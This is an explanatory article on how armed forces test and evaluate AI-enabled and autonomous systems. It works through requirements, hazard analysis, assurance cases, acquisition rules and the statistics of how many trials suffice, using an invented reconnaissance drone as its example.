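# Testing and evaluating military AI and autonomous systems when the armed forces are the testbed

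## What military testing is and why AI is hard to test

Armed forces use test and evaluation to find out what a weapon or other equipment can do, where it fails and whether ordinary troops can use it. Testing means collecting data on how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation means judging those data against stated criteria. The practice developed around guns, aircraft, ships and missiles, and it has its own ranges, commands and rulebooks. It is poorly suited to artificial intelligence and to machines that act without continuous human control. Armed forces are nevertheless buying and using both before testers have agreed on how to examine them. Evidence that a test programme would ordinarily gather beforehand then comes from exercises, the first units to receive the equipment and sometimes wars.

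The United States publishes more about its military testing than other countries do, so the ordinary method is easiest to see at its Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025).

### From the factory to the field

The manufacturer's engineers first test parts and prototypes to find faults and to show that the product meets the contract. Government testers join them for developmental testing, which takes place while the design can still change. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the purpose of developmental testing as providing feedback on the design and on combat capabilities before initial production or deployment.

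Operational testing, which only the government conducts, is meant to determine whether the system helps a unit do its job. Ordinary soldiers, sailors or aircrew operate the system under realistic conditions, and testers judge its effectiveness and its suitability, which is roughly whether the unit can keep it running in the field. The test articles (the exact versions under test) traditionally come from low-rate initial production, the small first batch a factory builds before full production. The results help officials decide whether to begin full-rate production or deploy the system. The government also runs live-fire tests to measure how well a system survives hits and how much damage its own weapons do.

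The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test organisations, which plan and carry out the government's share of this work together with the programme buying the weapon. Above them, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering makes policy for developmental testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational and live-fire testing and must approve the operational test plans of every major programme. Congress established the Director's office in 1983 (Breaking Defense, 2025), and the Secretary of Defense cut it back in 2025.

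None of these testers decides whether to field the weapon. Suppose a new radar detects 78 of 100 drones in rain. That count is a test result. An evaluator compares it with the requirement, say 85, checks whether the rain on the range resembled the rain where the unit will serve, and concludes that the radar falls short. The official in charge may field it anyway, because the old radar is worse or because a war has started, but in doing so accepts a known risk.

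American rules separate the evaluator from the official who decides whether a programme proceeds. Before a major programme goes beyond low-rate production, the director of operational testing must report to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Test and Evaluation Guide* (2016), the report covers the operational test's adequacy and results. Adequacy has to be judged separately because a system can pass a test that was too easy. Another reason for an independent view, according to GAO, is that programmes regularly start with optimistic assumptions about how they will perform in testing, and costs and schedules grow when the tests expose deficiencies late. In June 2025, the expected time to a first capability averaged about 12 years across 79 major programmes.

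### AI and autonomy

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes between autonomy and AI, terms that people often use interchangeably. It treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine and AI as one means of carrying out the task. Its example is a driverless vehicle making a delivery. A learned vision model processes the camera images, a route planner chooses the roads, and another component turns both outputs into braking and steering. The route planner may consist entirely of rules that programmers wrote. The vehicle is autonomous because someone has delegated the delivery to it, and it would still be autonomous if none of its components had learned from data. A program that ranks intelligence reports for a staff officer may be very good AI but have little or no autonomy. An AI agent, a language model that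 uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, combines AI and autonomy.

Testers therefore evaluate a component and the full system differently. They may measure the share of pedestrians that the vision model detects, but for the whole vehicle they check whether it delivers its cargo through traffic without harming anyone. A system can fail even if each component works well on its own, because a short delay or a badly calibrated sensor in one component can cause a serious fault elsewhere. Engineers have long tested aircraft flight controls this way, first separately and then in flight.

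The degree of autonomy can also change within one trip. A vehicle may drive itself on a clear road, pull over when it meets a construction crew, wait for a remote operator to steer it past, and then continue on its own. The handovers between vehicle and operator need tests too. Pentagon policy classifies weapons by whether an operator must select the targets. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, while a semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected.

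Most of what is new for testers comes from machine learning. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) classes AI that follows human-written rules as ordinary software, for which standard software tests are enough. In machine learning, instead of writing the rules, developers run a process that adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce its errors on a large set of examples. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and they generally have no plain meaning that a tester could check against a specification.

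### A shell and a drone

The ordinary method assumes that the design stays fixed, that someone has written down what the system must do, that failures repeat so engineers can find and fix them, and that a person is on hand to deal with whatever the designers did not foresee. These conditions are so familiar that testers seldom state them. An artillery shell meets them about as well as any weapon can, but they are all harder to meet for a small drone that steers itself to an area and picks out enemy vehicles with a learned vision model.

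An army can learn something about the shells it will fire months from now by testing others of the same design. A drone's maker, however, may release a new vision model a week after a trial, and the drones in use will then run software that the testers never examined. The Department of Defense concedes that its older purchasing routes are based on the assumption that a system stays static after deployment and needs no more testing.

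*Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* (Waterman, 2025), an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports how Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, compared the pace of older software upgrades with that of AI updates. The services used to upgrade large software systems in "blocks" every couple of years, which left time for developmental tests, operational tests and fielding in stages. AI updates, he said, may come "in hours and days, not months and years". An army could freeze a drone's software so that it stays as tested, but in Shanahan's view AI without regular updates goes stale and the enemy corrupts it. Machines that go on learning after delivery would be harder still to test, because any result applies only to the machine as it was on the day of the test. The Pentagon's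 autonomy guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and afterwards avoids anything brown. Such systems are not yet widespread.

An army can write most of its requirements for artillery as numbers, such as minimum and maximum range, precision and rate of fire. "Avoid obstacles" is much harder to specify. In a hypothetical example from the Department of Defense, engineers try to write this requirement for a robot arm that has to pick up a tool. If they forbid the arm to touch objects, it cannot pick up the tool. If they list the objects to avoid, the list cannot include everything that may turn up. If they drop the requirement as untestable, the designer has too little to work from. Requirements for crewed equipment have similar gaps, but a trained person fills them in, usually without comment.

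Machine learning undermines the assumption of repeatable failure more than any other. Suppose a shell lands on average 40 metres from its aim point at a range of 10 kilometres and 50 metres at 12. A tester can expect about 45 metres at 11, because the flight of a shell changes smoothly with range. Testers can predict from physics where it does not, such as near the speed of sound. Statistical test design depends on this smoothness because testers fire at a few well-chosen settings and interpolate between them.

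A drone may recognise a lorry from 300 metres and from 400, yet miss it from 350 when the sun is low. The Department of Defense warns in its AI guidebook that, with many learned models, a small change in the input can produce a sharply different output, and that the conditions that cause failure can be scattered among ordinary ones instead of lying at the extremes. In most cases no theory predicts which conditions these are, so interpolating between test results makes the system look more predictable than it is. Testers may also be unable to reproduce a failure because they cannot recreate the exact image that caused it. The department advises measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and looking for the worst case by deliberately trying to make the system fail.

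An artillery shell makes no decisions. An observer watches the target, and the battery can cease fire if a bus drives into view, whereas an autonomous drone has to notice the bus itself. Removing the operator takes away an independent layer of safety and moves much of the responsibility to designers, developers and testers. It also takes away someone who can find new ways to use a weapon. American aircrews, for example, worked out how to hit moving vehicles with the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for buildings and other static targets.

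When a system has no operator, testers must examine how the machine itself responds to combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and the enemy. The Department of Defense estimates that there are billions to trillions of possible combinations. Only twelve factors with six settings each give 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, combinations, and a simulator that ran one case a second would need about 69 years to try them all.

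The assumptions fail more badly for some systems than for others. A drone with frozen software and an operator who approves every strike keeps much of what makes the shell testable, but neither constraint makes its vision model less brittle.

### The armed forces as a testbed

"Testbed" covers two different things that armed forces do with new technology. As patrons, they pay for and try out inventions that are too immature for a market, and civilians sometimes adopt the results, as they did with satellite navigation. The Pentagon accounted for 50 per cent of federal research and development funding in fiscal year 2024, more than any other agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

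Failure is an ordinary outcome of research and often a useful one. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, backed a dogfighting program that easily beat a human pilot in simulation. When the program flew a real aircraft with a test pilot aboard, the novel manoeuvres that had excited people in simulation led the pilots to switch it off. No unit in the field had been relying on it. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told the story at the launch of *Safe and Effective* (2025), his CNAS study of how the Pentagon tests AI, and Waterman reported it.

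Armed forces also learn how a system performs by giving it to troops. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in Operation Epic Fury, US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, used the language model Claude through Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir. Real use can expose faults that would not appear on a test range. But it is a test only if someone records the conditions, the software version and the outcomes and judges them against stated criteria. Otherwise evaluators learn very little from the unit's experience. Failures are also more serious in real use, because they can harm soldiers, allies and bystanders.

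The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook describes the resulting dilemma but does not resolve it. In the scenario, commanders want an autonomous system for a coming operation, and sending it now could save lives, but it has behaved in unintended ways several times and testers have not tried it in some of the conditions it will meet. Shanahan expects units to do some testing themselves, since software cannot always go back to a central facility "in the heat of war", and he has suggested a special qualification for the people who would do it. He also warned against rushing systems into the field for fear of losing to China, because the military would then discover their faults in battle, against an enemy trying to counter them.

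### What "no settled method" means in late 2026

Testers have both requirements and guidance to work from. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets responsibilities and procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, while two guidebooks from 2025 cover developmental testing. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) explained that instructions and manuals set out what the Pentagon requires and guidebooks add detail. They were already inviting people to work on a second version of the guidebooks. GAO's auditors note that test guidance is generally not binding, so a programme may ignore it.

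The autonomy guidebook matches 29 methods to 15 challenges. The methods range from simulation and adversarial testing to assurance cases, which are structured arguments that link claims about a system to evidence. The Department of Defense gives no rule for when a tester has done enough. It calls the guidebook a "snapshot" and does not claim that the methods are sufficient for success or that the list is complete. It asks for thorough coverage of the conditions a system may meet, but by its own estimate there are too many to test them all. A test team could follow every recommendation and still have to argue, case by case, that its evidence is adequate. The AI guidebook, published in February 2025, says comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components and describes the testing of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, as "still in its infancy."

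Civilian research has not filled the gap. Studies of benchmarks for language models rose from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, according to *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* by CSIS, another Washington think tank. Only about 2 per cent concerned defence, and most of those dealt with text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity.

Shanahan said in April 2025 that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI or any other software that needs continuous updating. In the same talk, he said that nobody in the world tests better than the American services, as long as development is linear. This is one experienced man's opinion, and it is older than the autonomy guidebook. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks supports his view, saying that the operational test office had not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months.

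Using a single test procedure for every system would create its own problems. Wallin worries about the Pentagon "getting bogged down in process" and thinks an AI tool for personnel matters should face very different tests and criteria from a weapon. A settled method would have to set out which tests each kind of system needs and how much evidence a decision about it requires.

The binding policies are also due to change. GAO recorded that, as of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its department-wide test policies by the end of that year, and the Army and Navy expected to finish most of their own revisions by the end of 2027. GAO had asked for testers to be involved earlier, and for repeated cycles of testing, digital models of the system and regular feedback from users. Those changes would suit software that is continually updated, but they don't settle how much testing a learned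 model needs.

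## Turning a military need into claims that can be tested

Testers need to know what a system must do before they can plan a trial. Military needs usually start out as broad phrases, so the people who write requirements have to turn them into statements that a designer can build to and a tester can check.

An army wants a small, unarmed reconnaissance drone. The operator marks a vehicle on the drone's video feed, and then the enemy jams the radio link. The drone has to find the vehicle again, follow it without help and return with a record of where the vehicle went. The army's first draft of the requirement is that the drone "operates reliably in contested environments".

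Nobody can test a requirement that a drone "operates reliably" in a "contested" environment. "Operates" could mean that the drone stays in the air or that it keeps a vehicle in view. "Reliably" doesn't specify a rate. "Contested" could refer to a jammed radio, jammed satellite navigation, decoys or gunfire. A manufacturer and an army could sign a contract containing this requirement and understand it differently.

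### The operating envelope

The writers can start by replacing "contested environments" with an operating envelope, which states the places, weather, targets, opponents and tasks the army wants the drone to handle. All figures for the drone, here and below, are invented.

| | Inside the envelope | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Farmland and villages, paved and dirt roads | City centres, dense forest |
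| Light and weather | Daylight, visibility above 3 km, wind up to 10 metres a second | Night, fog, snow cover |
| Vehicle | Cars and lorries at up to 70 km/h | Motorcycles, tracked vehicles |
| Traffic | Up to ten other vehicles in view, some of the same model | Heavier traffic |
| Opponent | Jams the radio link and satellite navigation | Uses decoys or shoots at the drone |
| Task | Follows for up to 15 minutes, then returns | Follows for longer, or guides a weapon |

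According to the Department of Defense, a set of requirements should in theory be enough for an outside firm to build an acceptable system and for a test organisation to write the tests. This works for hardware, power and communications, but often fails for autonomous behaviour, where no trained person fills the gaps in the requirements. A pilot knows without being told that a car park full of white vans calls for more care than an empty road, but someone has to specify this for a drone.

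The size of the envelope is a compromise. A narrow envelope makes the claims easier to state and test, but an army that fights in winter cannot use a drone whose envelope excludes snow, even if the drone performed well in summer. A wider envelope covers more conditions but takes more trials to support. Soldiers should also be able to check the limits before launch. A unit can estimate wind and visibility, but it cannot tell whether the morning's light resembles the images on which the manufacturer trained the vision model.

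### Claims, thresholds and forbidden behaviours

"Operates reliably" becomes a short list of claims, each with a measure and a threshold.

| Claim | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the vehicle | Share of missions in which the marked vehicle is in view again within 60 seconds of link loss | At least 90% |
| Follows it | Of those missions, the share in which the drone keeps it in view for 15 minutes | At least 85% |
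| Avoids the wrong vehicle | Share of all missions in which the drone follows another vehicle for more than 10 seconds | At most 2% |
| Records the route | Share of recorded positions within 25 metres of the true one | At least 90% |

The Department of Defense advises writers to state what the system should do, and to leave out how it should do it unless the method is itself a need. People easily mistake their own habits for requirements. Operators tend to keep a vehicle in the middle of the picture, but requiring the drone to do the same would fail a good design that follows vehicles at the edge of a wide image. The department also recommends asking for the minimum capability needed and stating which decisions the machine may make. Here the drone chooses where to search and when to give up, and only the operator chooses the vehicle.

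Some failures are serious enough to need their own prohibitions. The drone must never leave the area that the operator drew on the map, never descend below 60 metres except to land, and never resume following a vehicle that has been out of sight for more than two minutes. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary of what American, Chinese, Indian and European experts agreed in unofficial talks, likewise recommends that test plans identify possible catastrophic errors and how to prevent, detect and remedy them. No number of successful flights can prove that the drone will never break a prohibition, so each prohibition also needs other evidence, such as an inspection of a simple, separate program that turns the drone back at the boundary.

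Claims and prohibitions can also contradict each other, as they did for the robot arm that had to grasp a tool without touching anything. If the marked vehicle drives out of the permitted area, the drone cannot both follow it and stay inside. The writers have to decide in advance which takes priority. They might decide that the drone should stay inside and record where the vehicle left, and that evaluators should leave the flight out of the "follows it" score. Without such a rule, the manufacturer's programmers will choose, and the army may not learn what they chose until a trial.

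### Fixed thresholds and human baselines

A fixed threshold is easy to put into a contract, and bidders know it before they start. But the right number depends on the difficulty of the course. Suppose trained operators with a working radio link keep the vehicle in view on 78 per cent of runs through a village. A drone that manages 84 per cent would outperform them but miss the 85 per cent threshold. On an empty road, the operators may manage 99 per cent, and a drone could meet the same threshold while performing much worse than they do.

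Comparing the system with trained people corrects for this, and the Department of Defense recommends taking baselines from existing training and proficiency standards. It acknowledges that suitable standards may not exist or may not apply to a machine, and in September 2025 it was still developing tools for this purpose. The comparison also costs more because operators have to fly the same course in the same conditions, and their skill varies.

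Once the drone's link is down, no operator can follow the vehicle, so a drone that does worse than an operator with a working link may still be much better than having nothing follow it. People and machines also fail in different ways. An operator who loses a vehicle usually notices, whereas a vision model can keep matching the wrong van with a high confidence score. Testers could reasonably compare the drone with people on finding and following vehicles, but keep fixed limits for following the wrong vehicle and for forbidden behaviours.

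### Component measures and mission measures

Engineers can run a vision model on thousands of stored images, repeat the test after every change and see which component is at fault. A mission trial tests whether the system does what the army needs, but each flight requires a crew, a vehicle and suitable weather, and a failed flight does not by itself show what went wrong.

A mission's success rate can be much lower or higher than those of its components. If a mission needs four components to work in turn, and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the mission succeeds about 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴), provided the failures are independent. But a detector that finds a vehicle in just 60 per cent of video frames has only about a one in 10,000 chance (0.4¹⁰) of missing it in all of ten frames, if the misses are independent. They often aren't, since a tree that hides the vehicle in one frame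 probably hides it in the next nine. The experts in the CNAS summary recommend measuring components, the whole system and the links between them. In a contract, acceptance should depend on the mission measure, because it is the only one that covers all of these effects. Component measures should be used to help engineers find faults.

### Average performance and worst case

Suppose testers fly the drone equally often in ten conditions. It finds the vehicle 97 per cent of the time in nine of them and 30 per cent of the time in the tenth, when the sun is low over a wet road. The average is 90.3 per cent, so the drone passes. If an enemy learns of the weakness and moves vehicles at dawn after rain, so that half the missions are flown in the tenth condition, the average falls to 63.5 per cent even though the drone hasn't changed.

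An average is the right measure for planning if its weights match how often the unit will meet each condition. A worst-case requirement, such as at least 70 per cent in every listed condition, is better when the opponent can choose the conditions. It takes more flights, because each condition must be tested enough times, and it may reject a useful drone for a weakness that a commander could avoid. It also covers only the conditions on the list. The army could require both an average and a minimum, and exclude from the envelope any condition in which the drone falls below the minimum.

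### Finding hazards in the control structure

Claims and prohibitions cover only the failures their writers thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding others. It treats safety as a control problem, in which an accident can happen even if no part broke, because something gave the wrong command for the circumstances. The Department of Defense recommends STPA for autonomous systems and describes four steps.

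Analysts first list the losses that matter and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. For the drone, one loss is that the unit acts against the wrong people, and the hazard that could lead to it is a record showing the wrong vehicle's route.

They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands whom and what feedback returns. The operator commands the drone's mission software, which commands the flight controller, which moves the aircraft, while video and position data flow the other way. Each controller acts on what *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis, calls a process model, meaning its internal picture of the thing it controls and its surroundings. When the enemy jams the link, commands and feedback stop passing between the operator and the mission software. The operator's process model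 goes out of date, and the software has to rely on its own.

In the third step, analysts look for circumstances in which each command would be unsafe. They ask four standard questions, applied here to the command "follow this vehicle".

| Question | Unsafe case for the drone |
|---|---|
| What if the command is missing? | The marked vehicle is in view and the drone goes on searching |
| What if the software gives it? | The drone follows a different van of the same model |
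| What if it comes too early, too late or out of order? | The drone starts following before it has worked out its own position, so the record is wrong |
| What if it lasts too long or too short a time? | The drone follows until it has too little battery to return |

At this point analysts assume the worst case and ignore any safeguards, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains. They identify causes in the fourth step, when they write loss scenarios. In one, a drone is following a marked white van when it and another white van go under a bridge, and the marked van stops there. The detector reports a white van coming out, the tracker picks the nearest match and the flight controller follows it. All three work correctly, but the drone is now following the wrong van. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025)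 cites this kind of case, where a loss occurs even though every component works properly, as a reason to use the method for AI.

The scenario adds a requirement that, after losing sight of the vehicle, the drone must either confirm the vehicle's identity from more than colour and position or mark the rest of the record as uncertain. It also adds a test in which testers must fly the bridge case with two matching vans.

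*RL-STPA* (2026) applies the method to a drone that learned to navigate by trial and error. The researchers listed ways its obstacle avoidance could be unsafe, including failing to avoid an obstacle and swerving when there was none. They examined its paths over 20 runs in scenes with one tree, a cluster of three trees, and one tree in medium wind. They traced one loss scenario to the drone steering away too weakly. A test that recorded only whether the drone avoided the tree could not have distinguished steering too weakly from not steering at all, and the two problems need different repairs.

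There is some evidence that STPA finds safety problems other reviews miss. The Department of Defense cites a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, in which experts applied it to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including ambiguous handovers between the human and the software and a transition manoeuvre that was assumed to be safe but might not be. The findings led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. The study covered only one aircraft and one expert team, and a count of issues does not show how many accidents the changes prevented. The department warns that results vary widely with the skill of the analysts and that the method does not produce probabilities. The army could therefore use it to identify the bridge case as one to test,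 but not to estimate how often the case will arise.

### Certifying one task at a time

An army can use task-based certification, in which evaluators approve a system for particular tasks instead of accepting or rejecting it as a whole, much as a pilot qualifies first to fly in clear weather and later on instruments. The drone might need one certificate for returning home after link loss, a second for following a lone vehicle in open country, and a third for finding a vehicle again in village traffic. If it passes the first two and fails the third, units can use it in open country while the manufacturer works on the third task.

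The Department of Defense contrasts this approach with the traditional one of checking each requirement in turn, and sees it as a way to field capabilities in stages and to withhold approval where a system has not proved trustworthy. It also acknowledges that realistic scenarios take time to build and that judging how well a machine performed a complex task can be subjective. Tasks can also change during a mission. A lone vehicle in open country may reach a village after four minutes, and by then no operator can call the drone back. The certificate is therefore only useful if the drone can recognise the edge of the village and stop there, so the army has to test that ability too.

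### An assurance case for the drone

An assurance case links the army's envelope, claims, prohibitions, hazards and coming test results in one argument. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and two research organisations that serve the government, sets out a process for building one. The top-level claim for every system is that, within its defined scope and throughout its life, it will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks". For the drone, the envelope supplies the scope, the table of claims supplies the outcomes, and the prohibitions and the limit on wrong vehicles define which risks are unacceptable.

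The developers then break the top claim down until each part is specific enough for evidence to support it.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The drone finds the marked vehicle | 112 successes in 120 range flights | The flights covered the ground, weather and traffic in the envelope |
| It rarely follows the wrong one | 1 case in the same 120 flights, plus the bridge test | The course included vehicles of the same model |
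| It stays inside the permitted area | Inspection of the boundary program, and 40 failed attempts to lure the drone out | The program is separate from the learned model and can overrule it |
| It does all this with satellite navigation jammed | None | None |

The tests did not cover the last row. The range had no permission to jam satellite navigation, so the drone had a good position fix on every flight, although the envelope includes flying without one. This also weakens the results in the other rows, because the drone uses its position to predict where a hidden vehicle will reappear and to judge how far it is from the boundary. The army can find a range that allows jamming, remove satellite jamming from the envelope, or field the drone and accept the risk in writing. Someone who read only "93 per cent success" in a summary would not know that the army had this choice to make.

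Reviewers should also challenge the rows that do have evidence. The Department of Defense calls such challenges "defeaters". One might be that soldiers who knew about the drone drove all the vehicles and never tried to evade it. Another is that 120 flights may be too small a sample for 112 successes to support a claim of 90 per cent.

Kapusta and colleagues divide the work into preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it after fielding. One reason for their approach is that specialists now review systems separately. A safety board may approve a robot's mechanics while security testers check its software for familiar weaknesses, and neither asks whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously. A single argument makes this gap easier to see, and several reviewers can use the same test report.

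The framework does not specify a required level of performance, an acceptable level of risk, or particular test methods. Developers set the criteria that others will use to express their confidence, and a system counts as assured once the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence and have accepted the case. A weak case could therefore meet the definition if its reviewers were in a hurry or wanted the product. The paper acknowledges that practical use needs more detail. Assurance cases also take a lot of work, and the Department of Defense notes that it is hard to say how much confidence a finished one deserves.

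### The Pentagon's rules for buying software

An American programme office buying the drone's software would probably use the Software Acquisition Pathway, a purchasing route built around short cycles of development and release. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it the required route for software in March 2025 (Lopez and Shinego, *Modern Software Acquisition to Speed Delivery, Boost Warfighter Lethality*). It therefore matters in practice whether the pathway's rules lead an office to write testable claims like those for the drone.

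In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) tested US defence acquisition rules on two invented programmes. One combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and runs on equipment near the front with poor communications. The other is conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. They took both through the planning phase in five episodes: data and data rights, testing, cybersecurity and traceability, upkeep after fielding, and human oversight. In each, the analyst looked up what the rules require and graded the guidance for the AI programme "explicit", "partial" or "absent".

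Testing received "explicit", and the other four received "partial". The grade for testing depends on supplementary guidance that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published in 2024. The core instructions require a test strategy and encourage automated data collection and reusable test scripts. But Lugo and Davis found them "less specific" on how to accept an AI system: what performance to require when outputs vary, how to describe the operating envelope, and how to evaluate a system when conditions change. By the study's definitions, the core instructions alone would probably have earned "partial". An office that missed the supplement could test the drone as if it were the flight planner, running each script once and recording a pass or fail, without stating a success rate.

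The rules had similar gaps in the other episodes. They do not require planning documents to set a standard for the quality of data labels, or to say what drop in performance should trigger retraining. No review checks, before development begins, that human oversight is technically possible. For the flight planner, the ordinary rules were generally sufficient in all five episodes. Lugo and Davis propose a separate branch of the pathway for AI that specifies what each planning document must contain.

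One analyst did all the grading, so we don't know whether another would have agreed, and the study did not follow a real programme. The paper cautions that its findings may apply less well to autonomous systems that differ from the one in its scenario, which could include the drone. The contrast between the two programmes is better evidence than the individual grades because the same analyst applied the same documents to both, although the analyst also knew what the study was looking for.

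The rules have changed since the study's documents were collected in November 2025. The Pentagon replaced its joint process for approving requirements in January 2026 and amended the instruction that governs all its purchasing routes in April, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. An instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires military organisations to determine the risks of each AI use, verify before deployment that performance benchmarks are sufficient, and monitor them in operation, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. Someone still has to decide what the benchmark should be for each use.

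### Requirements that fail in the test

A bad requirement can go unnoticed until the trials. Suppose the army had asked only that the drone "follow a vehicle". Three manufacturers test their drones at an airfield, and all three follow a single lorry driving at 30 km/h in clear light. The army still doesn't know which to buy, or whether any of them could follow a vehicle through a village. To guard against this, testers can enter a deliberately crude program, such as one that flies along the road at the vehicle's last known speed, and treat the test as too easy if that program passes too.

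Other requirements are too vague for evaluators to score consistently. Suppose the draft says that the drone must "respond appropriately" when it loses the vehicle. The vehicle drives into a barn, and the drone circles for 90 seconds and flies home. Under this wording, one evaluator could record a success because the drone did not follow the wrong vehicle, and another could record a failure because the vehicle came out a minute later. Before the army signs the contract, it could give two evaluators written descriptions of a few such incidents and check whether their scores match.

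Even a clear claim can be impossible to score if nobody planned how to collect the data it requires. To count how often the drone follows the wrong vehicle, evaluators need an independent record of where the right one was, for instance from a position logger inside it. If they have only the drone's own record, a flight in which it followed the wrong van with high confidence will look like a success. The Department of Defense wants people with experience of testing autonomous behaviour to be involved when the requirements are written, and they would probably identify the need for a logger at that stage.

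## How many trials are enough

The assurance case for the reconnaissance drone cited 112 successes in 120 flights as evidence that it finds the marked vehicle at least 90 per cent of the time. A drone with a true rate of exactly 90 per cent would do that well or better about 14 per cent of the time by luck. Reviewers who want to keep that chance below 5 per cent, a common convention, should not accept the claim, though 114 successes in the 120 flights would have been enough. The evidence on wrong vehicles is weaker. The drone followed the wrong vehicle once in 120 flights, but to show by the same standard that the rate is at most 2 per cent, the army would need 236 flights with only one such error.

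### The zero-failure rule

The simplest calculation assumes that every trial succeeds. *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Success-Failure Experiments* (2023) defines reliability as the probability that a trial succeeds, and assumes that trials are independent and all have the same probability of success. If the reliability is r, the chance of n successes in a row is rⁿ. Testers want a run so long that an unacceptable system would rarely produce it. For a confidence of C, they need rⁿ to be no more than 1 − C. Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

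n = ln(1 − C) / ln(r)

To show 95 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence, testers need 59 trials without a failure, which is ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = −2.996 / −0.0513 ≈ 58.4, rounded up.

| Reliability to show | Clean trials at 90% confidence | Clean trials at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

Cutting the permitted failure rate to a tenth of its value takes about ten times as many trials. Failures during testing also increase the number needed. To show 95 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence, testers need 93 trials if one fails and 124 if two fail.

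"95 per cent confidence" means that a system below the required reliability would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. People often misread it as a 95 per cent probability that the system is good enough.

The rule will also often reject a good system. A drone that succeeds 98 per cent of the time has only a 30 per cent chance of completing 59 clean flights. Statisticians call the chance of accepting a bad system the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. The *Reliability Test Planning Guidance* from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, recommends plotting the probability of passing against the true reliability, so that planners can see both risks before they book a test range.

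Reliability requirements for equipment that runs continuously are often set in hours between failures. If failures arrive at a constant rate, with an average of θ hours between them, the chance of running for T hours without one is e^(−T/θ). That chance falls to 5 per cent when T is about three times θ, so a failure-free run of that length shows with 95 per cent confidence that the average is at least θ. DOT&E gives the example of a howitzer that must average 62.5 hours between failures, which gives it a 75 per cent chance of completing an 18-hour mission. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a test team would have to run it for about 187 hours without a failure. The calculation doesn't suit parts that wear out, because their failure rate rises with age.

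### Fourteen flights with a new version

Suppose the drone's manufacturer replaces the vision model, and the army has time for only 14 flights with the new version. Twelve of them succeed, a rate of 86 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly 57 to 98 per cent. That range includes a drone that fails two missions in five and one that hardly ever fails, so the army cannot tell from these flights whether the update made the drone better or worse.

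Comparing two systems takes many more flights than people tend to expect. Suppose one drone succeeds 80 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent. The army wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and a 5 per cent chance of reporting one where none exists. The usual approximation for the number of flights with each drone is

n = 7.85 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196

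or about 200 of each. Telling 85 per cent from 90 takes nearly 700 of each. With only 14 flights each, the worse drone would match or beat the better one about three times in ten.

Testers can learn more from each flight by recording a measurement instead of a pass or fail. For example, the time the drone took to find the vehicle distinguishes an easy success from a narrow one. DOT&E advises using requirements based on duration where they make sense.

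### Choosing the conditions

Testers must also decide where and when to fly. Suppose a drone fails when a low sun shines on a wet road. Testers will miss the failure if they fly once with a high sun and a dry road, once with a low sun and a dry road, and once with a high sun and a wet road. Design of experiments is the statistical method for avoiding this. Testers list the factors that could affect the result, give each a few levels, and vary several at once in a planned pattern. Eight flights, two for each combination of sun and road, would give them a chance to see the problem. They can also use all eight to compare high sun with low and dry roads with wet. They fly in random order so that they don't mistake the effect of an afternoon wind for an effect of the road.

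The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) endorsed Pentagon guidance that calls for a stated goal, a measured outcome, the factors and their levels, and enough repetitions to detect important effects. It also criticised the common practice of reporting only a combined failure rate for different environments. If a system fails often in heat but seldom at ordinary temperatures, a commander needs both rates.

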